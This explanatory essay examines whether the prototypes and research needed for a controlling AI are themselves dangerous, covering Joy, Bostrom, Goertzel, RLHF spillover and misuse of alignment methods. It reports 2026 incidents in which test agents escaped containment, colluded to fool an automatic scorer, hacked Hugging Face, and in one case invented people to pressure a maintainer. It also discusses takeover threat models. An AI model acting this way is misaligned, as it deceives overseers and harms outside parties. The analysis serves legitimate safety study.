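# Is the research needed to build a safe controlling AI itself dangerous?

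## What is the problem?

Some plans for surviving dangerous technology end with a controlling AI, an artificial intelligence that its makers intend to stop others from making or using catastrophic technology, including other dangerous AI. The basic version of the idea assumes a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a weaker system might fail to stop the technology it is meant to control.

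Nobody has built a controlling AI, and few people would want to trust the first one untested. Its makers would want to build prototypes first to learn how it would behave. But a prototype strong enough to teach them a lot about the real thing may also be strong enough to do the damage that the plan is meant to prevent.

The problem also affects people who don't want to build anything soon. An interim restraint is any rule, agreement or pause that holds back dangerous technology until a lasting solution exists. If that solution is a controlling AI, somebody has to do the research for it while the restraint is in place, and the restraint may forbid that research.

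### The argument in five steps

A reader can get off at any of these steps, and people do.

1. Some technologies could cause a catastrophe. This assumes that some inventions are far easier to use for destruction than to defend against, and that superintelligence is achievable and is one of them. An article in Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, rejects the claim about AI, while the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable.

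2. Ordinary politics may not restrain them for long. This assumes that laws, treaties and inspections weaken or leak over the years while the forbidden thing gets easier to make. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, is more hopeful: he thinks that people could give up the dangerous lines of research and verify that others had done so too.

3. A controlling AI might make the restraint last. This assumes that the AI can outmatch whatever it polices and that its makers can solve alignment, which is the task of making an AI pursue what its designers or users intend. Joy rejects this step as well, because he expects defences of this sort to be as dangerous as the threats.

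4. Preparing a controlling AI requires prototypes. This assumes that theory, together with experiments on systems of modest capability (what an AI system is able to do, whatever people use it for), would leave too much unknown. Researchers who hope to settle alignment mathematically before anyone builds a strong system reject it.

5. Prototypes of that strength are among the technologies that need restraining. This assumes that no comfortable gap separates a system strong enough to be informative from one strong enough to cause a catastrophe. People who think a much weaker guard would do reject it, among them the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose proposed "AI Nanny" would be only mildly superhuman.

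The steps in the argument make claims of different strength. The worry requires only that a catastrophe, a lapse of restraint and a working controlling AI are all possible. The claim that the research requires prototypes is stronger, because a single alternative way of learning the same thing would refute it. How dangerous the prototypes are is a matter of degree, and depends on how powerful they have to be.

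What people would do next depends on which step of the argument they reject. Someone who trusts political restrictions to last can ask for a permanent ban and needs no controlling AI. Someone who trusts theory can keep the ban and fund mathematicians in the meantime. Someone who accepts all five steps plans to build a controlling AI, but the research needed to prepare for it is one of the dangers the plan lists.

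### Where the argument comes from

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when he published his essay in the magazine *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely held information, but he thought these newer technologies would need little beyond knowledge and that their products could copy themselves. He asked for relinquishment, meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and, to that end, on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

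Joy considered building defences instead. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, that would fight dangerous self-copying machines. Joy objected that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere itself. He also objected to shields against robotics and genetic engineering, saying the side effects of developing them would be "at least as dangerous as the technologies we are trying to protect against".

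Joy gives little argument for this claim. His only other example is missile defence, where he cites Arthur C. Clarke's guess that the technology for a total defence would produce weapons far worse than missiles as a by-product. Two examples aren't enough to establish a general rule, and counterexamples are easy to find. Better air filters and better monitoring of disease outbreaks, for instance, don't noticeably help anyone cause a plague. His claim looks stronger for AI, because the AI that protects us and the AI it protects us from would be the same kind of machine.

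Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment, since the United States gave them up unilaterally and a convention banned them in 1972. But he conceded that his three technologies don't divide neatly into commercial and military uses, so verification would have to work on an unprecedented scale and would reduce people's privacy. That is a large concession, because he relies entirely on politics to solve the problem. The transhumanist Max More objected on principle in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, and placed Joy in a long line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" hostile to the free pursuit of knowledge. Even if that criticism is fair, it doesn't settle whether the knowledge is safe.

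The idea of a machine as guardian comes from a separate source, *What is a Singleton?* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. Examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Such a machine might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom also wrote that a singleton could arise if whoever gained a decisive lead in AI used it to stop everyone else from catching up. These two remarks contain most of the modern picture of a controlling AI.

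His later paper supplies the case for wanting one. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he terms the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

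- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally;
- the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake;
- motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

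The same paper explains why ordinary politics might fail to restrain dangerous technology. Stopping technological development would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. Narrower limits can make sense, but secrets leak and other people rediscover them. Waiting for the danger to become obvious is risky too. During the Cold War both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. It takes years to negotiate a treaty and build its institutions, whereas a dangerous discovery in biology might be usable within days of publication.

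His own remedies, however, are human institutions: policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt at mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states. In his most extreme sketch, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI sorts the recordings, but human officers decide how to respond. He estimates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The vulnerable world hypothesis therefore supports the worries about catastrophe and politics, but it does not by itself show that the enforcer has to be a superintelligence.

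Bostrom allows for technologies that devastate by accident the first time somebody tries them, which bears directly on prototypes. His examples are bomb tests. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 bore them out. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. The world was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the one about the atmosphere. The first test of a controlling AI might also be disastrous, and nobody has equations for a prototype's behaviour as precise as the ones for burning air.

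### The sceptics' denial

An article in Persuasion takes roughly the view that superintelligence is a fantasy, in which case none of this matters much. The article argues against three beliefs that it attributes to people who fear extinction by AI. The first is that intelligence can be measured and used to rank machines against humans. The author replies that intelligence is a judgement, more like beauty, and that passing the bar exam does not make a machine fit to practise law. The second is that AI systems will improve themselves without limit. The article argues that computers have been translating and rewriting programs since the early days of the industry, and that nearly all improvement in the real world levels off. The third is that AI systems will develop their own goals and turn on humanity, which the author finds preposterous.

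These answers are weaker than they look. A system could be dangerous without ranking high on a single scale of intelligence if it can do particular things, such as plan an attack or break into computers. Even if improvement levels off, it could do so well above human ability, which would be enough for the pessimist's argument. AI systems also don't have to develop goals spontaneously, because people routinely give them goals and may give them bad or badly specified ones.

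In its better argument, the article accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses but objects to forbidding systems that might also design the vaccines. This assumes that defence will keep up with attack. If it does, the testing and approval of powerful systems, which the article favours, would be enough, and nobody would need a controlling AI. The assumption could be wrong where defence takes longer than attack.

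Someone could also doubt that superintelligence is near without rejecting any of the five steps. If they were right, there would be more time to find an alternative to the prototypes.

### Two ways a controlling AI can threaten

A controlling AI may escape its makers' control, or it may obey them and give them power over everyone else. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had already drawn this distinction in a passage that Joy reprinted. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but found his reasoning uncomfortably good. In one scenario, people hand more and more decisions to machines until they no longer dare switch them off. In the other, humans keep control of the large systems, but only a tiny elite has that control, and it no longer needs anyone else.

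Progress on alignment reduces one of the two dangers but increases the other. A controlling AI that reliably does what its makers intend is less likely to escape them, but the same reliability makes it more useful to a would-be dictator, since an "aligned" AI could be aligned with anyone.

Either failure would be hard to undo. Bostrom notes that when a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and its neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. He adds that a singleton could also be democratic and preserve internal diversity, and that one created in advance might share benefits more fairly than the winner of a technological race would. But a research team with a half-finished controlling AI would still have to reach such a good outcome.

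The dangers may also begin at different times. To escape, a system must be able to evade or overpower the people watching it. A prototype too weak to do that, but very good at surveillance, could already be very valuable to its owner.

### Changing the order, and three meanings of "dual-use"

The standard alternative to giving up dangerous inventions is differential technological development, which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom points out that this can help even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, because the protection may arrive before the threat. For example, he would promote the monitoring of disease outbreaks but discourage research on separating uranium isotopes by laser, because slightly cheaper nuclear power doesn't justify making bombs easier to build.

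He adds this to the picture of the urn by imagining elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. The difficulty for the controlling AI is that a band may tie the protective ball to the black one, in which case pulling harder on the protective ball doesn't obviously change which comes out first.

Such a connection is usually called "dual-use", a term with at least three meanings. In arms control, it mostly describes a single artefact with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear technology can make electricity or bombs, and a program that searches for new drugs can also search for poisons. Knowing about the artefact is enough to tell whether it is dual-use in this sense.

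Alignment researchers often use the word for work that raises both alignment and capability scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers, makes a system better at doing what people want and a better product. Both effects show up in measurements of that system.

In the argument about controlling AI, dual-use research is a prerequisite for both the protective system and the dangerous one. Today's scores may not capture this at all. Suppose someone worked out how an AI could rewrite its own program without its goals drifting. The result might improve no current product and change no benchmark score, yet a trustworthy controlling AI and a ruthless self-improving one might both require it. A trick that makes chatbots more polite and more popular might raise both scores without leading to either kind of AI.

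When careful and reckless developers need the same research, whether publishing it does harm depends on who else is working and what they still lack. Publication may put reckless developers ahead if that research is all they are missing. It may help if a careful project needs only that research while the reckless developers still lack many other pieces.

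## How does work on safe AI bring the danger closer?

Safety research can bring a catastrophe closer in five ways. Other developers may use a published method to build stronger systems. A prototype may do damage while its makers train or test it. Thieves may steal a model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A safety method may make an unsaleable system fit to sell, and the sales then pay for a stronger one. Finally, people with bad aims can also use a method that makes an AI reliably controllable.

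A laboratory that published and sold nothing would close two of these routes. It could still cause an accident, have its model stolen, or abuse what it had built.

### Accidents in training and testing

To find out how dangerous a system could be, testers have to let it try to do harmful things. They often switch off the safeguards that protect the public, because those would hide what the system can do, and rely on the containment around the test. In 2026 that containment failed several times, and some tests had less of it than the testers thought.

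The largest case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had not given the models direct internet access, but agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also entered four accounts on other services, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its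 customers' data or its products.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the break-in, so the public has to rely mostly on the company's own account of both.

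OpenAI described the model that did most of this as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. It was a strong system that its makers kept in-house to learn from, as a prototype of a controlling AI would be. A law that regulated only the models companies sell would not have covered it.

There had been warnings since 12 May, when agents began leaving each other messages during training. Later that month, an internal team saw some of these messages and also found agents using the internet when they were forbidden to. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Drawing on OpenAI's technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Prototypes are supposed to give early warning, but this is of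 little use if only the team that noticed the problem knows about it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

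Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor they did, so they took real companies for part of the exercise. This defence is reasonable for most of what happened, but it is weaker for Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, which recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5, a later model, noticed signs that its target might be real and reasoned them away. The newest stopped once it concluded that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic hopes this is a trend, but concedes that three isolated incidents can't establish one.

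The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then found that agents in one of its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the actions occurred in 10 of the test's 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

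Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counts this as an escape and reports that OpenAI disclosed two more on the same day. AISI says that its own case was not an escape, because it had deliberately left internet access on. The distinction matters for anyone planning prototypes. Stronger containment would have helped against an escape, but AISI allowed access because it wanted to see what a capable attacker could do with the whole internet available. Testers who cut off that access are safer but learn less about what such an attacker could do.

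These cases show that tests of dangerous abilities can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. None of them came near a catastrophe, and many of the causes were mundane and fixable, such as a network connection nobody had checked or a test nobody was watching. Safety research also doesn't deserve all the blame, since commercial developers would have built most of these models anyway, and without tests the same behaviour might have first appeared after release. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A controlling AI must be able to outmatch the people and machines it polices, so its later prototypes would presumably be good at getting past vigilant humans.

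### Published methods and the money they attract

Spillover is the capability progress that safety research causes, inside or outside the project doing the research. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF began as a response to an alignment problem. Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The robot then learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip.

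OpenAI went on to use RLHF on language models. After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. In early 2022 the company introduced InstructGPT, a set of models it made by training GPT-3 on answers written by people and then applying RLHF. Human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so an alignment method had improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size had.

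ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI trained it in nearly the same way and let anyone use it for free. By one widely repeated estimate, it had 100 million users within about two months. Microsoft announced a further investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google announced a rival chatbot in February.

Critics of RLHF argue that alignment researchers gave the industry a technique it lacked, published it, and so started a race that left less time for the harder problems that remained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a tiny amount of further training can undo the behaviour that such methods instil, so this behaviour looks to them like a "shallow behavioral gloss". On this view, RLHF provided the full commercial benefit of alignment but only a small part of the safety.

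Christiano replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that other companies would have reached the same point anyway. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He also thought that holding such methods back could be harmful, since people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden jump when they found out what it could do.

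Someone else would very likely have thought of asking users which answer they liked better. So the reply makes a convincing case that RLHF would have been invented anyway, but a weaker one about how soon. A delay of a year or two could have mattered a great deal if safety researchers had used it well. If others would soon have invented RLHF, its inventors also deserve less credit for its safety benefits, which would have come soon anyway.

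It is unclear how much of the race was due to RLHF. OpenAI made InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, the default model for its paying customers in January 2022, but no comparable rush followed in the ten months before ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT's free chat interface was responsible for much of the race.

Later alignment methods raise the same issue. Constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF, replaces most of the human judges with another AI that judges the answers by written principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that its inventors at Anthropic acknowledged the method would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". AI agents have recently begun to read published research too. During the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents found the published paper and code for the test they were taking and used them to work out how to cheat.

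Commercial incentives can bring the danger closer even if nobody copies the safety research. Suppose a new system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and no company would dare to release it. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 5 per cent, and a company accepts that risk and releases the system, partly because most of the victims would be other people. The research has made the system safer, but it has also raised the risk to the public from zero to 5 per cent. If the company would have released the system at 30 per cent anyway, the same research greatly reduces the public's risk. Safety research therefore increases the danger in this way only if developers are cautious enough to wait for some safety work but not cautious enough to wait for more.

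The scholar Tamlyn Hunt argues in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that efforts at "safer AI" serve to justify building stronger systems, in the hope that somebody will have a solution in time. He thinks that people will only ever find partial solutions to alignment and that a superintelligence would exploit any gap in them. He wants a global pause on developing the most advanced models.

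Hunt put this to two people who disagreed with him. Jan Leike, then in charge of safety at OpenAI, answered that nothing in the real world is perfect and that solutions are either good enough or not. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose work Hunt relies on, agreed that any solution would be probabilistic but thought that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt suggested that an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more realistic.

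Their numbers are guesses, but the disagreement is real. If Yampolskiy is right, the research is extremely valuable unless it also brings superintelligence forward by a lot. Hunt concludes too quickly that safety measures are no use if they aren't airtight, since aeroplane safety isn't airtight either. But his point about justification holds even if alignment is possible, as long as a system can look safe enough to investors some time before it is safe.

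### Theft

A careful project that succeeds produces a model worth stealing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that a thief who has the model's weights can retrain it to serve other aims, just as its designers could. The original careful training gives little protection because, as they argued about RLHF, further training can overwrite it at low cost. The thief also avoids the cost of training the model, which for leading models had already reached about $100 million by the time of their paper. They add that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

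Model weights have leaked before. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download about a week after the model's release. Meta had shared them with many people, and a project that guarded its weights closely would be harder to steal from.

Unauthorised use of a model is a milder failure than theft of its weights, because a company can shut out the users once it finds them but can't recall a copy. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* recounts how outsiders, with the help of information from a data breach, gained access to a model that Anthropic had restricted to a select group, allegedly because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. They did not get the weights.

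The AI could also steal the weights itself, and guarding only against outsiders would miss that threat. Anthropic stressed that in its three incidents no model had tried to copy itself out of the test. OpenAI's agents didn't take any weights either, as far as the company has reported, but they gained administrator access to a cluster inside the laboratory. OpenAI's changes afterwards included tighter control over weights.

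The risk of theft weakens the usual argument for letting the most careful people build a controlling AI first. The further ahead a careful project is, the more a thief gains by stealing its work, and a reckless group that was far behind could catch up in a day.

### When control works for the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether alignment that lowers the risk of escape must always raise the risk of abuse. They use "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, so their argument is about superintelligence.

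They first consider escape, in which a misaligned superintelligence might seize power because power helps with almost any goal. One objection is that extreme power may not be worth an AI's trouble, since it could pursue most goals more directly. They answer that taking over would be easy for a sufficiently superior system, and that more resources always help with open-ended goals. Another objection is that an AI might run on a bundle of learned habits rather than maximise a single goal. They reply that such a system could still plan, and that training could select for power-seeking habits because they are useful. They think the argument is credible enough to worry about, but don't claim to have proved that misalignment leads to takeover.

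The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that alignment makes abuse possible by definition, because a fully aligned AI does whatever its operators want, including terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. An AI is always aligned with some group, and the people at risk are those outside it, so nobody is at risk if the group includes everyone whose interests count morally. Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe from takeover but too unreliable for a would-be dictator's long-term plans. It could equally pose both dangers, if it were obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but still likely to escape.

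They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match its makers' goals now, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching when the makers change their minds. Suppose the makers of a controlling AI give it one fixed goal, such as preventing anyone from building dangerous AI, and make it ignore later orders. A future government then can't use it to oppress people, but nobody can correct it if the goal was badly specified. If the makers keep the ability to correct it, whoever replaces them inherits that ability and could use it to oppress people.

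Whether alignment work increases misuse depends on which methods people use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods, as well as representation engineering, in which researchers find the pattern inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen it. Someone else can use the same technique to weaken honesty. What a person can do to a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse, people who are allowed to train it further can change its behavior, and only those with the weights can alter its internal patterns. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods, to the extent that they work, probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call this conclusion speculative.

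Their case is weakest when it compares AI with and without alignment. They argue that misuse would be very hard without any alignment, because nobody could get the AI to carry out a plan. That's true, but by their own account an AI that nobody can direct might take over the world. They show that alignment research is likely to increase the risk of misuse, but they don't estimate by how much. A reader who thinks that takeover by a misaligned superintelligence is nearly certain could therefore accept their whole argument and still want as much alignment research as possible. The evidence from existing models is mixed. They cite two studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to people's plans for a biological attack, along with later reports from AI companies that suggest it does make a difference.

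They don't oppose alignment research, and they mention some ways to reduce one danger without increasing the other. Robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, doesn't obviously help anyone give the model worse goals. Less racing between AI developers, outside risk assessments and clear liability for harm might reduce both dangers. These measures would help with ordinary AI companies, but they would be harder to apply to the owners of a finished controlling AI, because the assessors would be trying to restrain the people with the most powerful system in existence.

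Misuse on a smaller scale is already happening. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the alignment community is unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They divide the tools by stage. Developers can filter the text a model learns from, train its preferences afterwards, or add instructions and filters when people use it. The early interventions cost more and change the model more deeply.

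Ball and Hackemann's best evidence comes from China. Its internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western models are affected too, because they learn from Chinese text that has already been censored, and some give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese. Private owners can also influence a model's answers. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok, and how its tone soon changed.

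China censored newspapers and search engines long before anyone worked on alignment, and it would surely have found some way to censor chatbots. Alignment methods make this censorship cheaper and subtler. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and nothing they describe is a catastrophe of the kind a controlling AI is supposed to prevent. But their cases show that misuse of alignment is more than a theoretical worry.

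### The climb to Armageddon

The harms discussed so far are side effects of safety work, so one could hope to avoid them and keep the safety. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne construct an argument that safety measures can make things worse by working. They present it as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible.

Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher and fall further. It would be kinder to let her fall now and break an ankle. The version for AI has four premises:

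1. A safety failure will happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. The argument is about expected harm, so an unlucky short fall may still be worse than a lucky long one. It also doesn't apply to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to ever more dangerous scalpels.

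Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, which limits how reliable it can get. They add that safety requires precision, which gets harder to improve with each step, like aiming ever closer to the centre of a dartboard, whereas destruction is as easy as hitting the wall. If safety and danger are evenly matched, chance fluctuations will eventually favour danger, and the later that happens, the more powerful the AI will be.

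Mitigators accept that AI will fail and want to limit the damage when it does. "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" replies that mitigation faces the same limits as prevention, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. Some mitigation may also delay failure, which would let AI become more powerful before it fails. The paper concedes that such a measure could still be worth having if it also reduces the harm, just as handles fixed to a rock face help a climber get higher but also let her slow her fall.

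The third group, called holists in the paper, object to the focus on the first failure. Some say that we learn from failures, and may learn more from a serious one. The paper replies that if chalk is bad on one climb, it is bad on every climb. Others say that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh even a final disaster, which the paper treats as a gamble. The remaining holists argue that if the worst is coming anyway, we may as well prevent the smaller disasters before it. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. We should clearly save it, even though that makes his first successful attack bigger. The paper accepts this but questions whether the course of AI disasters is as fixed as the terrorist's plan. An early AI disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, while AI that seems safe might attract funding and bring the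 final disaster sooner.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If failure is certain without safety measures and would be five times as bad with them, the measures still reduce the expected harm as long as they bring the chance of any failure below one in five. The paper's reply would be that the possible harm keeps growing, so the chance of failure would have to shrink towards zero. But the harm may have a limit. The paper concedes in a note that, if it does, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough that its failure might be fatal. Someone who thinks AI has already reached that point has no reason to withhold safety measures, because dying later is better than dying sooner.

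The comparison with the climber also breaks down after the fall, because AI developers who have had an accident can carry on, whereas a climber with a broken ankle goes home. Unless the accident persuades the developers to stop or slow down, the world suffers both the early failure and the later one. The incidents of 2026 were far too small to count as failures in the sense used in the argument, but they give some idea of how developers react. OpenAI delayed some training runs and shut away the model responsible, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first evidence. Both then began improving their containment and monitoring, the equivalent of better chalk for the climber, so that the work could continue.

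The argument is therefore strongest against measures that let AI keep getting more powerful. It gives no reason to oppose a halt, an interim restraint that stops all advances in capability, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence. A controlling AI is an awkward case, because its makers would have to build a more powerful AI than anyone else in order to stop further advances. If they succeeded, the second premise would no longer apply, since nobody would still be making AI more powerful. If they failed, the failure would involve the most powerful AI yet built.

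## Could the controlling AI be much weaker than what it guards against?

A guard doesn't always have to be stronger than what it guards against. A smoke alarm, for example, can't put out a fire, but it warns people while the fire is still small. If a modest AI could find dangerous AI projects early enough for people to stop them, its makers could prepare it by testing other modest systems, without needing a dangerous prototype.

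People have proposed several such guards. The best known is a good deal stronger than its name suggests.

### How weak is the AI Nanny?

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an AI that would keep the world's technology under control for up to 200 years while people work out how to create superintelligence well. A journal version followed in 2012. Like Bostrom, he doubts that existing institutions can restrain dangerous technology for long. His Nanny would have four main components:

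- general intelligence somewhat above the human level;
- connections to surveillance systems around the world, both online and physical;
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the like;
- a design built around an explicit list of goals, from which it calculates what to do.

One of the Nanny's goals strongly inhibits it from changing its goals, and another from rapidly changing its own intelligence. It must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and listen to thoughtful people who think it has misinterpreted its goals. It should also prevent technologies that would threaten its work and help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

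Goertzel calls this AI "mildly superhuman", but he also suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Humans outdo apes at nearly every cognitive task, so an AI with the same lead over us would be a superintelligence, not a mildly superhuman system. The limits on self-improvement stop the Nanny from getting much stronger, but it starts out very strong.

He relies on that strength to explain how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. But unlike the chimps, who have never built a human, the people under the Nanny's supervision would include its builders. They would know that such a machine is possible, and some of them would know how to make another.

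Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of "friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humanity while it rewrites itself. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green agree in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), at least about a Nanny as strong as Goertzel's.

Goertzel thinks the Nanny is much easier to build because it wouldn't radically improve itself, and keeping an AI's goals stable through radical self-improvement is hard. That removes one hard problem but leaves most of the others. The makers still have to choose the right goals, get the AI to adopt them, and foresee how something much cleverer than they are will interpret them. The inhibitions against self-modification are goals too, so they work only if the makers have already solved these problems. The rule against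 threatening technologies might even lead the Nanny to forbid a device for switching it off.

Goertzel admits that specifying the Nanny's goals is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He says it would be important to "get a feel for its realities" before giving the Nanny too much power. That means testing a prototype, and a realistic prototype would also be as far above us as we are above apes.

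The objection has become stronger since 2011. Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down. He conceded that making a Nanny might be harder if designers imitated the brain closely without understanding how the result worked. Today's leading systems are closer to that case. They don't imitate the brain closely, but they are neural networks, and their makers can't simply write a goal into the weights.

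### Four ways to make every AI safe

Turchin and colleagues distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Alignment is a local solution because a laboratory that aligns its own AI does not make other laboratories' AIs safe. They divide global solutions into four groups, which make different demands on whoever does the guarding.

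| Group | What the guard must detect and stop | What research it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: people ban or block advanced AI | Any serious project, anywhere | Ways to inspect laboratories and control scarce inputs |
| One AI: the first strong AI prevents others | Rival projects, including those of other states | Building and aligning that first AI |
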